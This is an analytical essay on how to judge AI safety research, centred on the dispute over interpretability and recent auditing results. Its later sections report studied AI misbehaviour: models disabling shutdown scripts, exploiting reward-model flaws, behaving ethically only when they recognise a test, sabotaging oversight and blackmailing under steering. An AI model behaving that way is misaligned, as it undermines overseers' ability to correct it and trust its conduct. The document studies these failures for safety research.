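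The effect on racing also illustrates Hendrycks and Mazeika's general complaint about causal chains. They think it's "simplistic" to require that all work reduce risk directly. Failures in complex systems often come from feedback loops and from several causes acting together, so they argue that the requirement excludes work with indirect effects, such as making a safeguard cheaper or improving an organisation's attitude to safety. The formula can account for a cheaper safeguard. If a cheaper audit raises the chance that the developer uses it from 0.6 to 0.7, the product rises from 0.045 to 0.0525, and every other route that relies on the same developer improves too. The formula works poorly for safety culture, which might change every link a little, and for racing, which changes the size of the threat.

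### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls a common misuse of this arithmetic the multiple stage fallacy. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost any claim look hopeless by listing more links. If every link gets 0.7, four links multiply to 0.24 and ten to 0.03. Yudkowsky also thinks people often ignore other routes to the same outcome and fail to estimate each link's probability on the assumption that the earlier links held. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects Silver judged the later stages by his original view of the race, without asking what he would believe after watching Trump win the early ones.

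Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no serious alternative path to add. He accepted that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, and that his first version had so many catch-all categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%. But he thinks breaking a large question into steps usually helps. He argues that people do this all the time to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, and do much better than by guessing the total.

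That comparison is weaker for AI safety. A business can observe thousands of customers going through each step and correct its estimates, but no one has yet observed an audit preventing a catastrophe.

Conditioning can make a real difference to the auditing example. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Careful developers use the method with probability 0.9 and act on a finding with probability 0.8, and careless ones do so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Averaged over all developers, the chance of using the method is 0.6 and the chance of acting on a finding is 0.5, which are the numbers in the example. Multiplying them gives 0.30. But the developers who use the method are mostly the careful ones, so the real chance that a developer does both is

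$$0.5 \times (0.9 \times 0.8) + 0.5 \times (0.3 \times 0.2) = 0.39$$

The chance of acting on the finding, given that the developer used the method, is 0.65 rather than 0.5, which raises the probability of the whole route from 0.045 to about 0.059. Conditioning can also lower a probability, as it did for the probe that does worse on deceptive models, so ignoring it can make a claim look either more or less likely than it is.

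Alternative paths are easier to add. If the company won't use the detector, a government institute might read the paper and run the test itself. If the company has a 0.6 chance of using the method, and the institute has a 0.25 chance of using it when the company declines, the chance that somebody uses it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

A researcher can also test a link's estimate by splitting the link. The 0.3 chance that the method works could become a 0.7 chance that the probe works on the next version of the model, a 0.6 chance that it then works on much more capable models, and a 0.7 chance that it still works on a model that is trying to hide. These multiply to 0.294, close to the original 0.3. If they had multiplied to 0.1, at least one of the estimates would be wrong, and the researcher would have to work out which.

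Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried a version of this check on an estimate of the threat. He gave probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and got about a 5% chance that AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He then rewrote the argument with three premises, and again in terms of things going well, and the risk was about 5% each time. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because he says he tried to make his numbers consistent. He also points out that using few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He treats 5% as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

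### What the estimates can support

Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He got about 1% when he used low values for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The auditing route is similarly sensitive. If all four link probabilities are too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true product could be from 0.009 to 0.23. These errors may well go in the same direction, since someone who is optimistic about one link is often optimistic about the others.

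The size of the threat is even more contested. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes its 75% probability of catastrophe from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, while surveys report medians of 5 to 10%. The 75% should be higher than the survey figures because it is conditional on AI development going at full speed from systems that automate software engineering to systems that outdo top experts at nearly everything. With a counterfactual share of 0.3, the auditing route removes about 1 percentage point of risk if the threat is 75% likely and about 0.07 points if it is 5% likely. Neither result is reliable enough to quote as the amount of risk that an auditing project removes.

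Comparisons between routes are more reliable than absolute estimates. Two routes that address the same threat rank in the same order whether the threat is 5% or 75% likely, provided that neither adds much risk of its own. If one person estimates both, some of that person's optimism also cancels out. A route estimated to be a hundred times better than another is probably better, but a factor of two means very little.

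Writing down the links also helps people see where they disagree. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that is very pessimistic about AI risk, went through the three-premise version and arrived at 77%, compared with Carlsmith's figure of about 5%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
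| Building advanced AI that plans and understands power is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed dangerous systems disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |

Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to make such systems safe and what happens after people deploy the dangerous ones, so arguing more about when AI will arrive wouldn't bring the two men much closer. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Soares says he used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about.

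A funder can also work backwards to find how good a link would have to be. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Gan therefore calculates how productive the research would need to be for a developer to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, it has to be at least 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, and even that may not be enough. In the auditing example, a funder who wants a reduction of at least 0.2 points would need the method to work with a probability of at least 0.44, if the other numbers stay the same. Judging whether 0.44 is believable is easier than choosing an exact probability, but it still depends on how reliable the reviewers' judgement is.

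Exploratory work may be worth doing for the uses it uncovers, but the formula can't estimate the value of a use until someone has thought of it.

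## Testing a route by argument: the dispute over interpretability

The formula needs probabilities, and in 2023 nobody had measurements that could supply them for interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, tested the routes by argument instead. After he gave a talk on how AI could cause a catastrophe, followed by a presentation on interpretability, somebody told him they didn't see the point of the research. On 17 August 2023 he published *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, which goes through Nanda's entries one by one and rejects most of them. He warned that he had preferred claims that were too strong so that readers could dispute precise points, and readers disputed them at length.

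### The questions Segerie asks

Segerie doesn't set out a method, but he returns to a few questions, most often whether a direct attempt at the goal would do better than interpretability. Nanda had hoped that companies would come to expect each other to interpret a model before releasing it. Segerie answers that companies can already test a model's behaviour for dangerous abilities, and he cites a paper with 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, none of which mentions interpretability. If the goal is cooperation between companies, he recommends working on governance. Nanda found the length of his list reassuring, but it worries Segerie, because he thinks that pursuing many goals with one project usually serves each of them badly.

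Segerie also asks what finished interpretability would look like. One answer is enumerative safety, which means listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. He thinks this fails even if researchers find all the features. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising guns. Abilities such as hacking come from many harmless-looking parts working together. A model's awareness of its own situation probably depends on ordinary features such as the date and time, and removing those would make the model worse. Another answer is to rewrite the model as readable code, but Segerie thinks anyone able to do this for GPT-4 would also know how to make it much more capable.

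In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, defined success as being able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it so well that a model built from such explanations would perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he estimated that the explanation would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought mechanistic interpretability was very far from this, because published explanations usually performed worse than much smaller models, even on carefully chosen examples. He was more hopeful about methods that start from a high-level concept, since these could be useful without meeting such an ambitious standard.

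Segerie argues that even complete success in interpretability would not be enough. People understand exactly how nuclear weapons work, and the weapons are still dangerous. Many of the catastrophes he worries about don't involve a deceptive model. This is his weakest test, because almost any single line of research fails it, and he admits that a version of the argument applies to alignment in general. Research that addresses one threat can be worth doing even if it doesn't address the others.

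The harms he worries about are safetywashing, people feeling that they understand a model when they don't, and interpretability helping companies build more capable models. His example of the last is the induction head, a part of a network that looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. He says understanding induction heads has already led to better architectures. Defenders of the field don't deny this, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists the same kind of advance, from induction heads to better state space models (an alternative design for language models), as a success. Whether such an advance is a benefit or a harm depends on whether the reader wants more capable models.

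Finally, Segerie asks what else the same people could do. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as others. He would have liked more of these people to work on governance or on tests for dangerous abilities. The programme's organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If his case is typical, discouraging newcomers from interpretability would often mean losing safety researchers. One person's story isn't enough to tell whether it is typical, and Segerie had no data on this either.

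### The case against prediction

Nanda's example for his entry on predicting future systems was an ability that appears suddenly during training, as with induction heads. Segerie's case against this entry has three premises:

1. Researchers found the sudden gain by measuring behaviour. They tracked the model's errors during training and tested whether it could copy a random series of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Interpretability only added that the gain coincided with the appearance of induction heads.
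2. Interpretability usually comes after the discovery. In grokking, a network that has only memorised its training examples learns, much later and quite suddenly, to solve new ones. Researchers noticed this before they studied what was going on inside.
3. Cheaper forecasts exist. Anyone who wants to know what future systems will do can read the latest conference papers and look at early AI agents.

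The first two premises concern the record up to 2023, which readers could check, but these premises don't show that the order will never change. One commenter pointed out that nobody claims today's tools can predict the future, and that researchers who could reverse-engineer GPT-4 would have a much better idea of how capable such systems could become.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Conference papers are a reasonable guide to what next year's models will be able to do, but a forecaster worried about deception wants to know what those models will do when nobody is testing them, and papers about models' abilities won't show that. Segerie's best example is also about abilities. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words correctly, but two months later a different system, Imagen, could, so studying the inside of DALL-E 2 to learn whether image generators could ever spell would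 have been a waste of time.

### The case against auditing for deception

Segerie calls auditing for deception the main motivation for interpretability and gives it the most space. He starts with Nanda's idea of examining random parts of a model and asks what auditors could learn from them. The best-known example at the time was a circuit, a group of components that work together, in the small model GPT-2. It explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" in a certain kind of sentence, but not why the model was considering those two names, and it has nothing to do with deception.

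His next premise is that the tools are too weak. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had divided interpretability into eight levels, and on Segerie's reading only the top two offer any way to deal with deception. Segerie put the field at level 2 and said there were already negative results at level 4.

Then there may be nothing to find, as some of Nanda's discussion group had also argued. Segerie quotes Hubinger, who compares a model that has never had a chance to seize power with a factory-cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. But Hubinger's deceptive model behaves well because it knows that somebody is overseeing it, so it must represent that fact somewhere. Auditors could find that representation even if the model has no plan for seizing power.

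The last premise is that other methods would work better. Segerie thought it about 60% likely that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to do much of their reasoning in text, where overseers could read it. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance. Segerie also recommended consistency checks, attacks designed to provoke bad behaviour, and small models built to be deceptive so that researchers could study them. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. He added Shah's objection that a rival would release a similar model anyway.

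These premises don't all depend on each other, which makes the case stronger than if they did. If the tools improved, the argument that there may be nothing to find would still stand. But the premises support different conclusions. Weak tools are a reason to wait or to build better ones, while better alternatives are a reason to work on something else.

### The replies

Rohin Shah gave his own view of DeepMind's interpretability work, rather than defending particular entries on Nanda's list. He saw the work as a bet on creating new "affordances", meaning new things that safety researchers can do and can build other techniques on. One example was a tool that automatically checks which topics come up in a model's internal reasoning. In debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, each debater could then criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated argument.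 He thought it would be very difficult to predict which of these affordances would arrive after years of work, so he didn't try hard to work backwards from them. He still had a way of choosing between projects. He was losing interest in studies that explained one more small algorithm with the usual methods, and he liked applying interpretability to a practical problem because a researcher who hasn't understood the model will fail at it.

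Shah also pointed out that Segerie's main objections to interpretability, that it could help capabilities and that a model can learn to evade it, apply to almost every other method for building aligned models. He suggested that Segerie should have criticized the theories of impact of alignment research as a whole. Segerie largely agreed. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and he had chosen interpretability partly because it was a narrower topic on which to practise his writing.

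Hubinger objected that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to catch deception with interpretability but left out his opinion that the other methods are even harder. If overseers found a deceptive plan in a model's written reasoning, they could train the model to stop writing such plans, but that might only teach it to hide them. He said that studying deception doesn't give anyone a way to discourage it. Hubinger had found a gap in Segerie's argument, because a comparison between methods has to apply the same objections to both. Segerie discussed at length how models could evade interpretability. He admitted that a model can also hide its reasoning in its written steps, but he thought training could keep this under control.

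Other critics complained that Segerie had asserted many of his claims without arguing for them. Richard Ngo, who also rejected this whole way of judging new science, noted that Segerie listed alternatives without making a positive case for them. For example, Segerie wrote that two YouTube channels had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, but gave no estimate for either. Segerie accepted that he hadn't made the case for governance work and hoped to do so in a later post. Ngo also disliked arguments of the form "I don't see how this would help", because nobody sees how until someone invents the method. A funder can still learn from such an argument that no one has yet described how the research would help, which is useful when someone is asking for money on the grounds that it will.

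Dmitry Vaintrob replied to Segerie's post in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He granted that a network could in principle hide deception so well that no method would ever find it, but thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce such a network. He also granted that nobody would understand a model down to every neuron, but thought deception might still be visible at a high level, just as engineers can check whether a bridge will stand without following every crystal in the steel. He was most sympathetic to the objection that the tools would arrive too late. Vaintrob gave none of his stories of how interpretability could work even a 50% chance, because he thought a merely plausible story was enough to refute a blanket argument. A plausible story does refute the claim that interpretability can't work, but it doesn't answer Segerie's main claim, that other work is a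 better use of the same people.

### Segerie's review of his own post

Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed the post and gave a range for how likely each claim was to have been right.

| Claim from 2023 | Chance he gave that it was right | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability doesn't predict future systems | Over 90% | He knew of no reliable prediction |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30–70% | Basically still true, but perhaps not in future |
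| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% | "Out of reach" was a little too strong, but the first major audits relied on behaviour |
| Listing every feature can't work as a safety method | 30–70% | SAEs worked much better than he had expected |
| Interpretability could be harmful because it helps capabilities | 10–30% | It hadn't significantly boosted capabilities |
| Useful results would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | Useful SAEs probably wouldn't advance capabilities much |

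His largest concession was about SAEs. He had been too confident that they wouldn't work, because friends had tried the idea before and it hadn't seemed to. He still doubted that anyone could use SAEs to certify a model. They reconstructed only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and a model running on such a reconstruction would perform very poorly. An SAE also won't show a deception feature if developers train it on a model with a hidden trigger, using only texts without the trigger.

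Segerie wrote that he couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that did better than classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Later in the same review, he called a result from the company Sieve interesting. Sieve claimed that an SAE controlled a model's output better than prompting or fine-tuning on a real task with prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. The claim came from the people who built the tool, but it was the kind of counterexample he had said he couldn't name.

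Segerie was still glad he had written the post. He thought people too easily claimed that a research agenda would help without examining how, and he still wanted everyone working on interpretability to read the post. He also admitted that he should have been more charitable about the benefits of understanding models better. His ratings are his own assessment of his work, but several of them are unfavorable.

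### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

After Segerie's review, researchers published two of the most direct tests of his claim about auditing. One of them, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), describes an auditing game run by researchers at Anthropic. They trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, so it had acquired a general aim of pleasing its grader. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. Three uncovered the hidden aim using SAEs, attempts to provoke odd behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

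The result is evidence against the claim that such audits are infeasible. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents about the flaws. If a model has an aim that nobody planted, its developer won't have such documents to find.

OpenAI's researchers studied a less artificial problem, in which nobody sets out to give the model a harmful aim. Betley and colleagues had discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each. When asked for quick ways to make money, a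 model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

To find the cause, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through both versions and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to see which features had become more active.
2. They took the 1,000 features with notable increases and used each one as a steering vector on the original model.
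3. They kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active, to work out what each one represented.

The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the set they examined.

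They also mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples were incorrect, or 75% of the code examples. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% were incorrect, while the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can give earlier warning than a standard test.

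The experiment also weakens Segerie's objection that a dangerous-looking feature may merely detect danger. Wang and colleagues observed that training had made the feature more active, and when they changed it, the model's behaviour changed too, so they didn't have to rely on the feature's label.

They call their audit relatively straightforward, though. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a short burst of training. When they ranked the features using the training examples instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they don't know how to check whether a feature causes misbehaviour when nobody knows what the misbehaviour is.

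Two of the team's other results favour Segerie's preference for direct methods. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test while its toxic persona feature rose, an apparent success for interpretability, but other behavioural tests showed that the model was more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often. A reasoning model trained to give bad answers sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character, which an overseer could read directly. The team says that SAEs helped it make progress faster than simpler tools did, but this is its impression, not a measured comparison.

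Later researchers have extended the finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal. They traced these features to a sample of a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers located the persona in the model before training any misaligned version, and compared that location with random ones of the same size. This partly answers Segerie's complaint that interpretability only explains things afterwards, though the researchers were still studying an effect that others had discovered by watching behaviour.

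So his objection to prediction has mostly held. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by asking ordinary questions, and the explanation came later, as it did with grokking. The early signal at 5% bad data does predict the results of more training on the same kind of data, but not how the next generation of models will behave.

### Nanda's change of mind

In May 2025 Nanda published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which concedes much of Segerie's case. Amodei had recently argued that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful systems highly reliable, and Nanda says he used to believe this. The argument for it is that a deceptive AI can easily say what people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda now thinks researchers were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than their own tools, which also make errors.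 He doubts that either approach can be highly reliable against systems far smarter than people, and loosely suggests that high reliability would mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. He thinks it could be valuable for the powerful systems that arrive before superintelligence. Even for those systems, it probably wouldn't be his first choice, since monitoring a model's written reasoning looks easier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

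A commenter on Nanda's post identified a separate weakness in the auditing route. Auditors who find a deceptive model must still convince other people that it is deceptive, and the commenter was somewhat sceptical that internal evidence could do this. In the release example, the model might behave perfectly in every test while a probe indicates that it is lying. If the managers don't trust the probe, its result won't change their decision.

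### What the questions could have settled in 2023

Segerie's strongest claims were the ones that people could check when he made them. The circuits that researchers had explained were tiny and had nothing to do with deception, and behavioural tests were ahead. His question about direct alternatives led to a conclusion that was still mostly right in 2025, when the interpretability tool that worked best in one prominent audit was simple steering. But the question is biased. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on their own measures, the work that survives will be whatever improved the measure, whether or not it produced understanding. Segerie's test would therefore help a company choose a tool for this month's release, but it might mislead someone deciding which tools should exist in ten years.

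His worst forecast was about the speed of progress. In August 2023 he saw few convincing ways to handle neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and the first influential results from SAEs on language models came out that autumn. His questions would not have helped him foresee this, because they covered the tools as they are or would be if finished, not how quickly they could improve. He also correctly showed that interpretability could do harm by helping capabilities, but he made the mistake of not estimating how much.

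Segerie would have avoided one error in 2023 if he had used his own questions more carefully and asked whether each of his premises still applied to a model that wasn't trying to deceive anyone. He dismissed Nanda's entry on auditing a training run in one line, saying that mostly the same critiques applied as for deception. But several of those critiques assume a model that hides its aims or has no reason yet to think about them. The OpenAI models weren't hiding anything. They had picked up a bad character from their training data, and a feature showed it before the standard test did.

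## Testing a route by evidence: intermediate goals and proxy tasks

In 2023 Segerie had to test the routes by argument, partly because the models of the time rarely did the things he worried about. By late 2025 models recognised tests, exploited flaws in their training and sometimes resisted shutdown, so researchers could study these problems in real systems. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its procedure for studying them in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and wanted a better way to tell whether its work was making progress.

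### From a theory of change to an experiment

Researchers start with a theory of change, use it to choose a North Star (an intermediate goal), and then choose a proxy task. For example, if the North Star is to stop models behaving differently in tests, the proxy task is to suppress a behaviour that a current model shows because it recognises a test. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering vectors, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop a new method only if these fail.

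The team's criterion for a good proxy task is whether success would make the researchers believe they had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this depends on. Let $M$ mean that a method will work on the future models that matter, and $S$ that it succeeds on the proxy task:

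$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(S \mid M)\,P(M) + P(S \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

In the auditing route, the illustrative chance that the method works is 0.3. Suppose a method that works would pass the proxy task 90% of the time. If a method that doesn't work would pass 60% of the time, success on the proxy raises the 0.3 only to 0.39. If it would pass 20% of the time, success raises the 0.3 to 0.66. A proxy task is therefore most useful when methods that would eventually fail are unlikely to pass it.

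One project the team supervised shows how to design a task with this in mind. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model learning it without changing the data. They ruled out changing the data because cleaning it would have taught them nothing about cases where cleaning is impossible. After several failed ideas, they found a method that removes the unwanted concepts from the model's activations and could prevent emergent misalignment.

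The team's argument for simple methods rests partly on an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that it would shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to let the shutdown happen. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They didn't need to examine the model's internals. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

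### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

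Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's report on the model's evaluations, describes the design. The researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several of the ten features that had grown most on the alignment tests were for fake or fictional content. The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent test recognition. Ten were SAE features, including the ones that had grown, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They subtracted each vector while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to do wrong, including one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan.

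| Test set | How often the unsteered model remarked that it was in a test | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most; 0–5% for most vectors |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is therefore the top of a range, from the most effective vectors on the most responsive of these three test sets. Anthropic's researchers also set the steering strength by hand, aiming for the largest observable effect that didn't badly degrade the model's output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns against optimising a vector to produce misbehaviour, which is what the experiment is supposed to measure. Researchers should tune the vector only to reduce test recognition. If the effects Anthropic's researchers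 aimed for included misbehaviour, their tuning may have raised the figure.

Anthropic concludes that test recognition explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the invented temptations and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under the same steering, which suggests that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to test recognition. When the steered model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

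It's harder to establish that the vectors removed only test recognition. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model isn't enough to make it misbehave. But a vector could still have mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the prompts used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

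*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of proxy tasks. Success on a proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would fit the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, a steering vector that worked by weakening a model's ethical restraint would produce misbehaviour even in a model that would have behaved perfectly in real use, and auditors would draw the wrong conclusion. For a cleaner check, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations, which lets researchers compare the behaviour that steering brings out with the behaviour they trained in.

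DeepMind's team was also surprised that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Interpretability researchers had put enormous effort into SAEs, and the team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against an abstract idea like test recognition. The system card's results are more favourable to SAEs, which showed the researchers which concepts had grown during training. In a separate experiment, where an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts and the other was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content.

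Lindsey's team didn't follow the procedure that its result illustrates. The researchers began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment, and they found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

### The reversal on sparse autoencoders

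DeepMind's team adopted proxy tasks after its own disappointment with SAEs. For much of 2024 it tried to improve them on the two quantities in their training formula, reconstruction error and sparsity, and it found designs with lower error at the same sparsity. But an error of zero seemed highly unrealistic, and the researchers didn't know what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team had hoped that SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, but it later wrote that in the six months after the first influential results of late 2023, it learned little about whether they could.

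In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a test of SAEs on a task that people outside interpretability care about, detecting harmful intent in a user's request. They chose a version where they thought SAEs would have an advantage, in which the detectors had to cope with new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). A probe that reads only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that reads the whole activation.

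They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks. Other requests looked harmful but weren't, such as those that asked only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless alterations that hadn't appeared in training.

An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on around 20 features fit the training data and handled fresh requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, contrary to the team's prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests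 than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information needed for the task.

Smith and colleagues called this disheartening but not enough to change direction on its own. But other groups were getting similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that SAE probes didn't consistently beat simpler methods even in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction error might be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. Farrell and colleagues reported negative results on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model, and Wu and colleagues did so on steering. Bricken and colleagues, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith's team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat other methods. The team cut back its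 fundamental research on SAEs and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

The decision looks sound, but the harmful-intent task supports it less strongly than the scores suggest. After seeing the results, the researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. For example, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If a good SAE would often fail the test, failing it is weak evidence against SAEs. The team's criterion for a proxy task covers only what success would show. Researchers deciding whether to abandon a method also need to consider in advance what failure would show.

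SAEs remained useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that an SAE feature that separated harmful from harmless requests very well was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in a dataset by reading the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

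In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda likewise rates SAEs highly for suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect. OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona feature this way, and Vetter and colleagues later found similar features in other models.

### Measuring and understanding

In May 2026 *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objected to this way of judging interpretability. It distinguishes between whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and whether their method improved a chosen number, such as a rate of deception. A project can do well on either measure and badly on the other. The essay predicts that a field which tries to use both will end up using only the second, because everyone can see when a number has improved. Interpretability researchers would then have the extra work of dealing with a model's internals while competing with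 people who only need to prompt the model.

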